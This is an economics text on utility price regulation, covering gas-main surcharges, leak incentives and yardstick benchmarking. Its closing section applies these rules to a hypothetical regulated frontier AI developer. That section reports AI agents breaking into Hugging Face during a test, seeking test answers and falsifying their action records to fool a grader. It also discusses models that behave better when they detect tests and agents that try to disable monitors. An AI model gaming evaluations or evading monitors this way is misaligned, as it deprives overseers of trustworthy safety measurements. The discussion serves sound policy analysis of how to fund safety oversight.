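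A true-up differs from a full pass-through mainly in timing. A company that collects 20 and spends 10 holds the other 10 for a year, which is worth 0.5 at 5% interest unless the regulator makes it pay interest. The yearly correction also gives the regulator a chance to check the spending.

Refund accounts and use-it-or-lose-it allowances have almost the same effect on profit. Regulators tend to use refunds for programmes they have already costed, and use-it-or-lose-it allowances where the details are still uncertain, as Ofgem does for cyber security. Under either rule, the company pays for any inspections beyond the 20, even if they prove necessary. It also has no reason to find a cheaper way to do the same work, and it may spend any money left over on something of little use.

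None of the four alternatives to the cap rewards the company for inspecting, so somebody still has to require the work and check it.

Equipment is different because it earns a return. If the company buys 100 of new main under a surcharge, customers pay 10 in the first year, so the company gains 1 after its own costs of 9, as it would under cost-of-service regulation. Under the cap without a surcharge, it would have lost 9. A surcharge for equipment therefore removes the penalty for replacing pipes and adds the incentive Averch and Johnson described to replace too many.

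A surcharge need not include the full return. Under a 2025 Iowa rule (Iowa Legislature, 2025), gas utilities can recover the cost of certain safety investments between reviews, but the return is only their average cost of debt. If debt costs 4%, compared with the 6% return in the example, customers pay 8 in the first year instead of 10. The company then loses 1 instead of gaining 1, which is still far better than losing 9.

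### Replacing iron and steel gas mains

Cast-iron pipes crack and bare-steel pipes corrode, so American gas companies have been replacing both for decades. In February 2011, five months after San Bruno, a leaking cast-iron main exploded in Allentown, Pennsylvania, and killed five people. That year the head of the federal pipeline safety agency, PHMSA, urged states to replace their riskiest pipes faster. By 2020, 41 states and the District of Columbia had surcharges or similar arrangements to encourage faster replacement, according to *Effective Gas Safety Spending* (2025), a presentation by the Future of Heat Initiative, a non-profit group that advises on gas regulation.

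Pipeline & Gas Journal reports that iron mains fell from 39,342 miles in 2005 to 27,771 in 2015, and the American Gas Association's *Natural Gas Pipeline Infrastructure* gives 14,608 miles for 2024. Removal sped up from about 1,160 miles a year in the first period to about 1,460 in the second. Surcharges may have helped, but companies were already removing iron mains before most states adopted them, and federal safety rules became stricter at about the same time. Another 24,610 miles of bare, unprotected steel were still in use in 2024.

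Pennsylvania had 1,221 fewer miles of bare steel main and 461 fewer miles of iron main in 2024 than in 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025). The state's six largest gas utilities spent $11 billion on accelerated replacement between 2013 and 2025. The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *The Cost of Heat* projects that customers will eventually pay $18 billion to $30 billion for this work, including financing and investors' returns. The coalition campaigns against gas heating, and its projection adds up payments over several decades.

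Nationally, gas utilities' spending on pipes and delivery tripled in a decade to $28 billion in 2023, according to Inside Climate News' *The Hidden Culprit Behind Rising Gas Utility Bills*. Infrastructure made up about 70% of customers' bills in 2024. The article also cites the coalition's estimate that customers would have saved $130 billion by 2023, or $1,723 per household using gas, if investment had stayed at its pre-2010 pace. That estimate treats all the extra investment as avoidable, but companies would have had to replace some of those pipes later anyway.

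The safety record has not visibly improved. The Future of Heat Initiative found that neither serious incidents nor leak rates had fallen, and it cites PHMSA's concern in 2024 that the rate at which companies eliminated leaks had stayed constant. Leak counts are an imperfect measure, because a company that searches harder finds more leaks. The causes of incidents are more informative. Of 703 incidents on gas mains between 2010 and 2024, 58% happened when somebody dug into a pipe. Failures of the pipe, a weld or a joint caused 9%, and corrosion caused 3%. A new plastic main does little to prevent excavation damage, so even a complete replacement programme would not prevent most incidents. However, a few explosions like Allentown's account for much of the danger from old iron, and these figures count them the same as any other incident.

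### Leaks that customers pay for

When gas escapes from a utility's pipes, customers usually pay for it. For example, a utility that buys 100 units of gas at $5 each and loses 2 of them charges its customers $500 for the 98 that arrive. American regulators have treated lost gas as a cost of doing business since a Supreme Court case in 1935. In a 2013 survey of state commissions, 19 of the 41 that replied answered "None" or something similar when asked what incentive they gave utilities to manage these losses.

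In *Price Regulation and Environmental Externalities*, Hausman and Muehlenbachs (2016) tested whether utilities leave cheap repairs undone because they can pass the cost of lost gas on to customers. A company that paid for its own lost gas would repair leaks until the last repair cost as much as the gas it saved. They therefore estimated how much utilities spent to prevent the loss of a thousand cubic feet of gas and compared it with the price of the gas.

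A utility with bad pipes may spend a lot and still lose a lot of gas, so Hausman and Muehlenbachs could not simply compare spending with leaks. They instead used a change in federal safety rules, which from 2010 required every distributor to assess its risks and plan to reduce them. The rules put the most pressure on the leakiest utilities. For each extra thousand cubic feet that a utility had lost per mile of pipe before 2010, it cut its losses afterwards by an additional 430 cubic feet per mile. Hausman and Muehlenbachs then checked how much more the leakiest utilities spent on operations and maintenance.

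| For each thousand cubic feet of gas | Value or cost |
|---|---|
| Spending on leak detection and repair | $0.48 |
| Average price utilities paid for gas, 2010–13 | $5.67 |
| Climate damage from the leak | About $27 |
| Cost of preventing the leak by replacing mains | $48 to $211 |

The estimate of repair costs is imprecise, and the true cost could be zero, but even the top of the range, about $2.30, is well below the price of the gas. The true gap may be wider because the estimate assumes that repairs last one year, and many last longer. Utilities were evidently leaving repairs undone that would have paid for themselves several times over, and they began to do some of them only when the safety rules became stricter.

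A gas utility recovers the cost of lost gas almost automatically, while any repair spending above the level in its prices comes out of profit until the next review. Repairs also take managers' time. The utility therefore has reason to prefer losing gas, even though customers pay for repairs too in the end. Repair spending did not rise when gas was expensive, which is consistent with customers bearing the loss.

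Replacing mains was far more expensive. Hausman and Muehlenbachs estimate that it cost about $1.2 million a mile, or $103 per thousand cubic feet of leakage prevented under their preferred assumptions. The value of the gas saved, the climate damage avoided and their highest estimate of the safety benefit add up to about $35 per thousand cubic feet. Replacement may still be worthwhile in dense neighbourhoods with very leaky pipes, and they warn that one rare disaster could change the safety estimate.

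Utilities with a surcharge for replacing pipes spent 17% more in total than those without one. Nearly all of the difference was in capital spending, which was about 26% higher, while operations and maintenance spending was no different. This matches the prediction that surcharges lead utilities to favour equipment, but states may have granted surcharges to companies that were already replacing their pipes.

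They suggest letting each utility charge customers for the average leak rate instead of its own. If the average is 2 units in every 100 and a utility loses 3, it pays for the third itself. If it loses only 1, it keeps the value of the unit it saved. This is difficult because leaks are hard to measure. Utilities estimate losses by subtracting the gas they sold from the gas they bought, and in about 30% of the yearly records the result was negative.

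### Water mains

Pennsylvania introduced the best-known water surcharge, the distribution system improvement charge, in the late 1990s. It pays for replacing worn mains, valves and hydrants between price reviews, but not for pipes to new customers, which bring in their own revenue. The state limits the charge to a small percentage of the bill and resets it to zero when the company's overall return exceeds the allowed return.

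That last condition addresses a weakness in most surcharges. Costello points out that new pipes reduce maintenance costs, but the ordinary price still includes the old costs until the next review. Suppose a new main costs 100 and saves 2 a year in repairs. Customers pay 10 for the main in the first year, and the company also keeps the 2 it saves. A company with enough of these savings can earn more than its allowed return, which gives it a reason to postpone the next review. Costello suggests that commissions with trackers should require utilities to file for reviews at fixed intervals.

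### California's wildfire accounts

California lets its electricity companies record the cost of carrying out their wildfire plans in memorandum accounts. A company pays for the work first and later asks the commission for permission to charge customers, who do not have to pay for anything the commission finds unreasonable. The company can recover the cost of work that nobody foresaw at the last price review, but it bears the risk that the commission will refuse.

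A balancing account gives the company more certainty. The price includes a forecast of spending, and the account records how far actual spending differs from it. In a one-way account, the company refunds any unspent money to customers and bears any excess, as in the refund row of the table. In a two-way account, customers also pay for the excess. PG&E received two-way accounts for tree trimming and wildfire equipment in its 2020 price review, with further scrutiny if spending went well above the forecast.

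Under these accounts, PG&E no longer profits by leaving trees uncut, as it could when it kept the money it didn't spend. But it can also recover the cost of trimming in the wrong places unless the commission catches the mistake. The accounts do little to change its preference for burying lines, because buried lines can still earn a return.

### The dispute over surcharges

Critics object most to the loss of cost control. A utility that recovers every dollar has little reason to bargain with its contractors, and regulators often examine costs less thoroughly for a surcharge than in a full price review. RMI (2026), an American energy research group, also lists a stronger incentive to gold-plate and the risk that customers pay twice. Costello explains that a company can move its repair crews onto main replacement, where the surcharge covers their wages. The ordinary price still includes those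 wages, so the company collects them twice and the repairs are delayed.

Surcharges also make utilities less risky investments, which should lower the return their shareholders require. But a study for Kentucky's legislature found that regulators often do not reduce the allowed return to match, according to RMI's *Careful Management Of Cost Trackers*.

National Grid's Boston division spent an average of $4,780 to repair a leak and $4.7 million to replace a mile of main, according to Based Rates' *Erase and Replace*, a newsletter critical of gas utilities. It calculates that replacing a mile with four leaks costs about 245 times as much as repairing the leaks. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because old pipes keep leaking and a new main lasts for decades. But even if four new leaks appeared every year, repairing them would cost about $19,000 a year, while a new main with a 40-year life,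 financed at 5%, would cost about $350,000 in its first year. Replacement would have to improve safety a great deal to justify the extra cost.

The gas industry defends the programmes as safety measures. The American Gas Foundation's *Gas Distribution Infrastructure* (2012) estimated that about 9% of the country's mains were made of leak-prone materials and that replacing them would take up to three decades at the then-current pace. The industry argues that waiting for price reviews slows necessary work, and that utilities choose which pipes to replace according to risk. The American Gas Association's *Natural Gas Pipeline Replacement Programs Reduce Systemwide Emissions* also credits replacement with cutting emissions by more than 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent since 1990.

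The industry is right that the ordinary price review discourages prompt replacement, and refusing all surcharges would bring back the incentive to wait. Its argument about priorities is less convincing. If companies chose projects strictly by risk, they would probably spend more on preventing excavator damage and on finding and sealing leaks. The Future of Heat Initiative blames the companies' risk models, which do not direct capital spending to where it reduces risk most. It also notes that lining an old metal main costs a third to a half as much as replacing it.

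Massachusetts now requires gas companies to analyse repair, relining and alternatives to gas for each replacement project. The District of Columbia has cut Washington Gas's proposed replacement programme and demanded closer oversight, according to the Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Momentum Brief* (2026). RMI wants companies to again face the risk that regulators will not let them recover wasteful spending. This would restore some of the pressure to control costs, but companies might again hesitate to do work that later proves necessary.

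## Yardstick competition: comparing firms when there are few of them

A company that can recover every dollar through a surcharge has little reason to economise. Under yardstick competition, the regulator instead bases a company's revenue on the costs or performance of comparable companies, so the company's own spending does not affect what it may charge. Hausman and Muehlenbachs's proposal to charge gas customers for the average leak rate would apply this idea to a single cost. The method gives companies a very strong incentive to cut costs, but it needs many similar companies, and few industries have them. It also does not reward quality unless the regulator includes quality in the comparison.

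### Shleifer's rule

Modern work on the subject begins with Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, who proposed that the price a monopoly receives should depend on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), in *Yardstick Competition*, a study for the Dutch government's economic research bureau, explain how the rule works. The regulator sets each company's price at the average marginal cost of all the others and adds a fixed payment equal to what the others spent, on average, to reduce their costs. If the regulator cannot make such payments, it can use average cost instead:

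price for company i = total cost per customer of the other companies ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of companies. Suppose there are three companies with equal numbers of customers, and company C cuts its cost from 110 to 100.

| Company | Cost | Price | Profit | Price after C's saving | Profit after C's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 105 | +15 | 100 | +10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | −5 |
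| C | 110 | 95 | −15 | 95 | −5 |

C keeps the whole saving of 10 because its price depends only on the costs of A and B. Under an ordinary price cap, C would lose the saving at the next review. C will therefore spend money on cutting costs until the last pound spent saves only a pound, which is also the best level of spending for society. Customers of A and B benefit immediately. If all three companies reach the same cost, each price equals cost and no company makes an excess profit.

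C keeps its whole saving because the regulator leaves C's own cost out of C's price. If the price were the average of all three costs, C's saving would lower its own price by 3.3 and C would keep only 6.7. Under the same rule, C would keep 93% of a saving if there were 14 companies and half if there were two.

The rule also adjusts prices for cost changes that affect every company. If higher wages add 5 to each company's costs, every price rises by 5 without anyone having to forecast the increase. A storm that raises costs only in C's district raises the prices of A and B but not C's.

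### How Ofgem and Ofwat compare companies

British regulators use comparisons to set price caps, but they do not follow Shleifer's formula. For its 1999 and 2004 reviews, Ofgem plotted the operating costs of the 14 electricity distributors against a measure of size that combined customer numbers, electricity delivered and network length. According to Jamasb and Pollitt, Ofgem fitted a straight line through the 14 points and then shifted the line down to the best performers. Each review used data from a single year.

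Suppose the fitted line predicts a cost of £50 million for the best performer, which spends £40 million. Ofgem shifts the line down by £10 million. For a larger company with a predicted cost of £65 million, the standard is now £55 million. If that company spends £70 million, its efficiency score is 55/70, or 0.79, and its gap is £15 million. Giannakis and colleagues report that in the 1999 review, inefficient companies had to close 75% of their gap by 2001/02. This company's allowance would therefore fall to £58.75 million. Ofgem expected the best performers to save a further 7.5% by 2004/05.

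Ofwat sets its allowance for running and maintaining water networks in a similar way. Its statistical models use several years of data to predict each company's costs from features such as the number of properties, the length of the mains and how densely customers live. In recent reviews it has set the standard at around the level of the best quarter of companies rather than the single cheapest one.

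### Outliers, hills and old pipes

A standard based on the best performer is only as accurate as that company's figures. Suppose the best performer really spent £45 million on operations but recorded £5 million of it as capital. Ofgem would set the standard for each of the other 13 companies about £5 million too low. If they all had to close 75% of their gaps, they would together lose nearly £49 million a year in allowances. Under Shleifer's average, the same mistake would cost each of them about £0.4 million. An average protects against a bad figure only if it covers enough companies. With three companies, the mistake would cost each of the other two £2.5 million.

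Differences in geography can also look like inefficiency. If C's cost is 110 only because its district is hilly, C loses 15 per customer however good its managers are. The regulator can adjust for hills, as Ofgem adjusted its data for regional differences, but 14 data points are enough to estimate only a few such effects. Canoy and colleagues consider differences in past investment especially hard to correct for. A company that recently rebuilt its network needs fewer repairs than one with fifty-year-old cables, even if its managers are no better.

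Different statistical methods can also give different results. A regulator may find large gaps between companies with one method, while a company uses another to attribute its gap to weather and luck. The regulator then has to defend its choice in court. Pollitt (2026), in *The Role of Benchmarking in Incentive Regulation*, advises regulators to use several methods and, where they seem equally reliable, to give each company its highest score. He also suggests allowing for error by limiting X or by not requiring companies to close the whole gap within one period.

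Shleifer thought his rule would probably work better than cost-of-service regulation even if the regulator corrected poorly for differences between companies. That is plausible for costs, but a company whose old network makes it look inefficient has to save money somewhere, and maintenance is one of the easiest places to cut.

### How companies influence the comparison

Companies can improve their scores without becoming more efficient. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, surveyed eight electricity regulators that benchmarked companies. All eight reported possible attempts to move costs between businesses, such as from electricity to gas, and to influence the choice of method. These reports were suspicions, and Jamasb and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as gaming is partly a matter of judgement.

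If the regulator compares only operating costs, as Ofgem did, a company can appear more efficient by building more network. The new lines make it look bigger for the same operating cost, and it also earns a return on them. Comparing total expenditure removes much of this advantage.

Companies may also time their costs to influence a price review. Di Tella and Dyck found that Chilean electricity distributors cut costs in the first years after a review and let them rise before the next one. A company would gain nothing from this under Shleifer's rule, because its own costs never affect its price. Under Ofgem's method, the best performer sets the standard for every company, including itself, so it has a reason to spend more in the year Ofgem will use.

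Companies could also agree not to cut costs. Suppose all three have costs of 100 and prices of 100, and their managers would rather avoid the effort of cutting costs. If A secretly spends 4 to cut its cost to 90, its price stays at 100 and it gains 6, so it has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Shleifer argued that companies might not know who had broken it. But if the regulator publishes the prices, the others can see that theirs have fallen to 95 while A's has not, and they can punish A by cutting their own costs, which lowers A's price. Such an agreement is easier to keep among three companies than among 180, the approximate number of distributors in Norway in the early 2000s.

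### Mergers

A merger can raise profits under yardstick competition without lowering costs. If A and B from the first table merge and their average cost stays at 95, C is the only company left to compare them with, so their price rises to 110. Their combined profit on one customer from each district rises from 15 to 30, and their customers pay all of the increase.

Common ownership of A and B weakens the incentive to cut costs, even if the regulator still compares the two firms separately. If A cuts its costs by 10, B's price falls by 5, so their owner keeps only half of the saving. By 2007, seven owners controlled Britain's 14 electricity distributors.

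Ofgem responded by charging merging companies for the lost information. In 2002 it estimated the loss from a merger of two distributors at £32 million, and it reduced the merged companies' allowed revenue by that amount over five years. A merger could still go ahead if it would save more than that.

In England, the Water Industry Act 1991 required ministers to refer mergers between large water companies to the competition authority, which considered whether having one fewer company to compare would make the water regulator's job harder. In 1996 Wessex Water and Severn Trent each tried to buy South West Water. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission found that either takeover would damage the regulator's ability to compare companies, and the government blocked both. Parliament relaxed the rule in 2014, so the authority can now clear a merger without a full inquiry if the damage is likely to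 be small or the benefits to customers outweigh it.

A large number of companies does not remove the problem. Agrell and Teusch (2020), in *Predictability and strategic behavior under frontier regulation*, found that Norwegian distributors behaved as expected if some of them were merging to influence the standard. Earlier evidence of gaming came from anonymous questionnaires and simulations. This study examined real companies under a real scheme, though it could not observe their motives.

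### Quality under a strong cost incentive

Yardstick competition can spread a decline in quality from one company to the others. Suppose C saved its 10 by halving its maintenance. The prices of A and B still fall by 5. B is now losing money, so it has a reason to cut maintenance too.

Tangerås (2009), in *Yardstick Competition and Quality*, modelled two companies and a regulator with a reliable measure of quality, and found that spending on quality could rise or fall when the regulator began to compare the companies' costs. The direction depends on how the two companies' productivity is statistically related, not only on which one is more productive.

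*Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås 2002) gives a reason why quality might rise. Regulators often don't know whether a company's costs are high because the work is difficult, and have to leave it some profit to get an honest answer. Holding quality down limits that profit. If two companies use similar technology, the regulator can use the costs of one to help check what the other says, so it can leave less profit and set quality higher. The result assumes that the regulator chooses the best possible contract and receives some information about quality. Shleifer's rule on its own pays nothing for quality, so the result does not apply to a regulator that uses the rule without adding a quality payment.

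The largest practical example is American hospital care. In 1983 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay hospitals a flat rate for each patient, based on the national average cost for that diagnosis. The average stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985. A 1991 research survey, cited by Tangerås, found little direct evidence that care had got worse. But a hospital earns more if a good reputation brings in more patients, which gives it a reason to protect quality that an electricity distributor doesn't have.

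### Research that rivals can copy

Yardstick competition also discourages a company from making improvements that its rivals can copy. Suppose A, B and C each have costs of 100, and A can spend 6 per customer on a project that saves 10.

- If only A can use the result, its price stays at 100 while its cost falls to 90. A gains 4 after paying for the project.
- If B and C copy it at no cost, their costs also fall to 90, and so does A's price. A loses 6 on a project that saves 30 across the three companies.

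Dalen (1998), in *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives*, found the same pattern in a model where the regulator cannot commit to a contract before companies invest. Compared with regulating each company separately, yardstick competition increases investment that benefits only the investor and reduces investment that benefits the whole industry, such as developing a better way to find cracks in old pipes. Canoy and colleagues think this worry goes too far, because regulators revise prices only every few years and a company can profit in the meantime. In the example, A would recover its 6 if B and C, or the regulator, took long enough to catch up. Paying for research separately, as Ofgem does through its innovation funds, avoids the problem.

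### Adding quality to the comparison

A regulator can include quality by estimating what poor service costs customers and adding that to each company's costs. Each company's price is then the average of the other companies' totals, minus the cost of its own poor service. In the first example, suppose power cuts cost each of A's customers 20 a year, compared with 5 for B's and 2 for C's.

| Company | Cost | Cost of power cuts to customers | Total | Price | Profit |
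|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 110 | 88.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 105 | 106 | +6 |
| C | 110 | 2 | 112 | 105.5 | −4.5 |

Company A was the most profitable when the regulator compared only costs, but it now makes a loss. It can no longer gain by saving 10 on maintenance if the extra power cuts cost its customers 12. Giannakis and colleagues compared British distributors and found that those with the lowest costs were often not the most reliable, which supports this approach.

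Comparing companies' service quality only works for kinds of service that vary enough to measure. This leaves out rare disasters, although a regulator could compare how often the companies inspect their equipment. Canoy and colleagues agree with the multitask model's conclusion that the cost incentive should be weaker in dangerous industries such as nuclear power, which means giving up most of the benefit of yardstick competition.

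### Foreign companies and a company's own past

Regulators with too few companies at home can compare them with companies abroad. In a 2005 table that Jamasb and Pollitt reproduce, 18 of 26 European countries had a single regulated electricity transmission company. European energy regulators had already commissioned Jamasb and Pollitt's *International Benchmarking and Regulation of European Electricity Distribution Utilities* (2001) to compare local networks across borders.

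Comparing firms across countries adds differences in wages, accounting rules and safety law to the usual differences in terrain. Brophy Haney and Pollitt (2012), in *International Benchmarking of Electricity Transmission by Regulators*, surveyed 48 national regulators and concluded that transmission is particularly difficult to benchmark because so many features of a grid might explain its costs. They warned that bad comparisons could make investors less willing to pay for new lines. Few of the regulators thought this was happening, but many more accepted that it might. Foreign figures are therefore probably more useful for checking a company's claims than for setting its revenue by formula.

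The remaining option is to compare a company with its own past, as the British and Australian targets for power cuts do. Terrain doesn't change from year to year, so it largely drops out of the comparison. But a company that starts with poor service gets an easy target, and if the regulator resets targets based on recent performance, a company that improves gets a harder target later. Shleifer's rule was meant to remove this weakness.

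American state commissions often set X from the average productivity growth of the whole industry, which a single company can barely influence. Pollitt thinks that setting a common X this way and sharing gains between companies and customers may serve customers about as well in the long run as setting separate targets for each company. Comparisons are most useful in the first few reviews, when companies differ most, and become less reliable as the gaps close. He recommends that regulators with complicated models test them against simpler ones.

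## How each design would pay for safety at a regulated frontier AI developer

No government sets the prices of a frontier AI developer, so comparing price rules for one requires assuming that a single company, or a very small group, comes to dominate the market and that a regulator then decides what it may charge. The utility cases suggest that no ordinary price rule would pay such a company for safety work that outsiders cannot see. Cost-of-service regulation would favour spending on computers over spending on researchers, and a price cap would let the company keep the money it saved by cutting safety work. Payments for good test results could reward the company for models that behave well only in tests.

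### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman (2026) quotes him in *AI as a Public Utility* and asks which parts of the industry to regulate and with which legal tools.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had already made the fuller case. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. Training a model costs a great deal and answering a question costs little, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a company grows, as it does for a utility with an expensive network. More users may also bring more data and therefore better models.

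Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before anyone abuses a dominant position, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. The rules could stop cloud companies from also selling models, or make companies serve all customers on equal terms. Regulators sometimes combine equal-access rules with price controls that allow a reasonable return on capital. For model developers, though, Narechania and Sitaraman mostly discuss equal access. They doubt that freely available "open" models will provide enough competition, since anyone who runs one still needs chips and cloud services from a few large companies.

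Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They count three or four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Each of the four had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the previous two or three years. Open models from companies such as DeepSeek are about six months behind.

Following the leading developers is cheap because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months, and because a developer needs vastly more of it to make a model only somewhat better. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained a better model the next year for just over $5 million, not counting research costs. Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters much less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose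 answers can be checked.

Their own figures do not quite rule out a natural monopoly, because a single supplier would still have the lowest total cost. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering questions, and takes in over $10 billion. If two companies sold identical products and split those customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, and with four companies it would be $9 billion. But they argue that the products differ, that many customers will pay for more than one, and that the innovation is worth more than the duplicated training. OpenAI's price for a million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) fell from $10 for its o3 model to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 within a year. They would reject utility regulation even for a monopoly, because nobody, including a regulator, can forecast which research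 will succeed.

McNish (2026), in the Vermont Law Review, lists criteria for treating an industry as a natural monopoly, including lasting economies of scale or network effects, little difference between products, and a long enough period of apparent monopoly. Model developers probably fail the last two today, and the big cloud companies come closer to meeting them.

This could change if the cost of training rises faster than followers can find cheaper methods, or if the developers of open models stop releasing them. Safety rules could also reduce competition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies and governments to "pace the frontier". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, objects that only large companies could afford to comply with such rules. If governments allowed only a few companies to train the most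 capable models, competition would hold down prices less, and pressure for price controls would probably follow.

### What safety costs a developer

A developer's safety spending goes on staff who test, study and monitor its models, on the computing power those staff use, and on security against both theft and escape by the company's own AI agents. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking skills. Delay also costs money, because a finished model earns nothing while the company checks it or fixes a problem.

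No frontier developer appears to publish a total for its safety spending. The public figures are for outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The American Conservative puts Anthropic's contract with the consultancy Accenture, one of its evaluators, at $1 billion over five years. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the contract would cost an average of $200 million a year, almost three times what METR raised in those six months.

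Even a regulator with full access to the accounts would struggle to say what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful to customers, and security protects both trade secrets and the public. Even for gas pipelines, where spending is much easier to classify, PG&E and the state's consultant disagreed by almost $380 million about whether the company had underspent.

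### An invented developer under five price rules

Suppose a regulated developer collects $10 billion a year and spends $600 million of it on safety. All the figures for this company are invented.

| Safety work | Yearly cost ($m) |
|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 250 |
| Computers for tests | 200 |
| Security | 100 |
| Outside evaluations required by law | 50 |

The developer could cut its spending on research staff by $100 million a year without any outsider noticing. Its gain over five years would depend on the price rule.

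| Price rule | Gain over five years ($m) | Earlier case it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of service, with prices following costs each year | About 0 | American utilities that earned a return on equipment |
| Five-year price cap | 500 | PG&E's gas pipelines before 2010 |
| Price cap with quality payments | 500, less any payments lost | British payments for fewer power cuts |
| Price cap with pass-through of required evaluations | 500, since the staff are outside the pass-through | Surcharges for replacing American gas mains |
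| Yardstick with three developers | 500, and the gain continues afterwards | Comparisons of British electricity distributors |

These predictions are inferences from utilities, and they assume that customers cannot easily leave.

### Cost of service favours computers

The developer's test computers cost $500 million and last five years. If the regulator allows a 10% return and investors need 8%, in the first year customers pay $100 million for depreciation, $50 million for the return, and $50 million for electricity and upkeep. Over the five years, as the computers lose value, investors earn $30 million more than they need. They earn nothing extra on the $250 million a year the developer spends on staff.

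Averch and Johnson's theory therefore predicts that a developer would have plenty of machines for running automated tests and too few people to study the results. PG&E similarly prefers burying power lines to changing the settings on its existing lines. To correct this bias, a regulator could follow Ofgem's treatment of total spending and add the same fixed share of all safety spending to the asset base, whether the money goes on computers or salaries.

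The developer would also earn a return on training computers, and it needs far more of them than test equipment. On $10 billion of training computers with the same five-year life, investors would earn $600 million more than they needed, twenty times the gain on the test equipment. An electricity network that buys too many transformers mostly wastes its customers' money, but a developer that buys too many computers can train larger models, which may be more dangerous. This rule could therefore create more work for the safety team without adding staff.

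Cost-of-service regulation has one clear advantage for safety. Suppose each month's delay to a new model loses the developer $200 million in sales but saves $80 million in the cost of answering questions, a net loss of $120 million. If the regulator lets prices rise to cover the company's costs, investors lose little by waiting, just as a long reactor shutdown cost American utilities little under a fuel clause. The company would have less reason to release a model early, but also less reason to quickly fix the problem that caused the delay.

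### A five-year cap and the safety staff

Under a price cap, a developer that cuts its annual safety spending from $600 million to $500 million at the start of a five-year period keeps $500 million by the next review. Customers might not notice the cut. The regulator may then allow only the lower annual amount in future, as Ofwat did when it based allowances for English sewers on past spending. PG&E also collected revenue based on forecast costs, and its managers approved less for pipeline inspection than its staff requested.

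The judge in that case relied on the company's internal budgets because nobody disputed them. A regulator could get the same kind of evidence by requiring the developer to report each year what its safety teams asked for and what they received. These reports would reveal a cut before an accident did, though they would not establish the right amount of spending.

Some savings would be harmless, such as a cheaper way to run the same test, but others would be hard to judge. When METR's staff helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer under a price cap would profit from replacing its reviewers with such agents, and the regulator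 might receive just as many reports as before.

Under a price cap, the developer also loses $120 million for each month of delay. A cap on total revenue would remove that loss, since the company would collect the same amount with or without the new model. Without the model, the company would even save the $80 million cost of answering questions, so the regulator would have to make sure customers still got a service.

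An unregulated developer permanently keeps what it saves on safety, because no regulator reviews its prices. Its incentive to skimp is therefore much like a capped company's, so a cap would not create the problem. Competition, reputation and the threat of lawsuits restrain developers today, but a regulated near-monopoly would face less competition.

### Paying for test results

Paying for quality requires a way to measure it, and AI safety has many measures. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes two common methods. Evaluators send a model harmful requests and record how often it refuses, or they try to get around its safeguards through role-play and repeated questions. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that refusal rates and single-question tests may not show how models behave in practice. A model may refuse a dangerous request at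 first but comply after a user rewords it several times.

A more basic problem is that models can behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. Suppose also that the regulator pays the developer $20 million for each percentage point by which the measured rate falls below 5%.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured misbehaviour | Real misbehaviour | Payment ($m) |
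|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Half | 2.5% | 5% | 50 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 90 |

The developer earns $90 million although the model is no safer. It need not intend this, because training a model until it does well on tests may also teach it to recognise them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work with OpenAI which found that awareness of being tested changes how models behave, and that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for as training progresses. According to The American Conservative, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers and afterwards altered the records of their actions to mislead the automated grader.

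Utilities have manipulated their figures too, as Southern Water did with its sewage samples. But an AI model, unlike sewage, can behave better when it is being tested, so a measure of its safety can be wrong even if everyone at the company is honest.

Timing is another difficulty. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers used to see a model shortly before its public release, too late to catch the Hugging Face break-in. A payment based on the finished product would not have reflected that incident.

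Payments might work better for a developer's ability to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI already tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable the monitors. Outside evaluators could plant 50 such incidents a year without warning, and the company could be paid for each one it caught. If cutting $100 million in staff costs reduced the number caught from 45 to 30, the payment would have to exceed about $6.7 million per incident to make the cut unprofitable. A regulator might guess a far lower figure. The planted incidents would also have to resemble real ones.

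Penalising a developer for each real incident it reports would be a mistake, because the company would have a reason to look less hard for incidents and its staff would have a reason to keep quiet about them. For the same reason, America's nuclear regulator did not want states to base payments on its ratings of power plants.

### Passing on the cost of required evaluations

If the law required outside evaluations, the regulator could let the developer add the $50 million cost to customers' bills. As with other surcharges, the developer would then have no reason to skimp on the evaluations and little reason to bargain over the fee.

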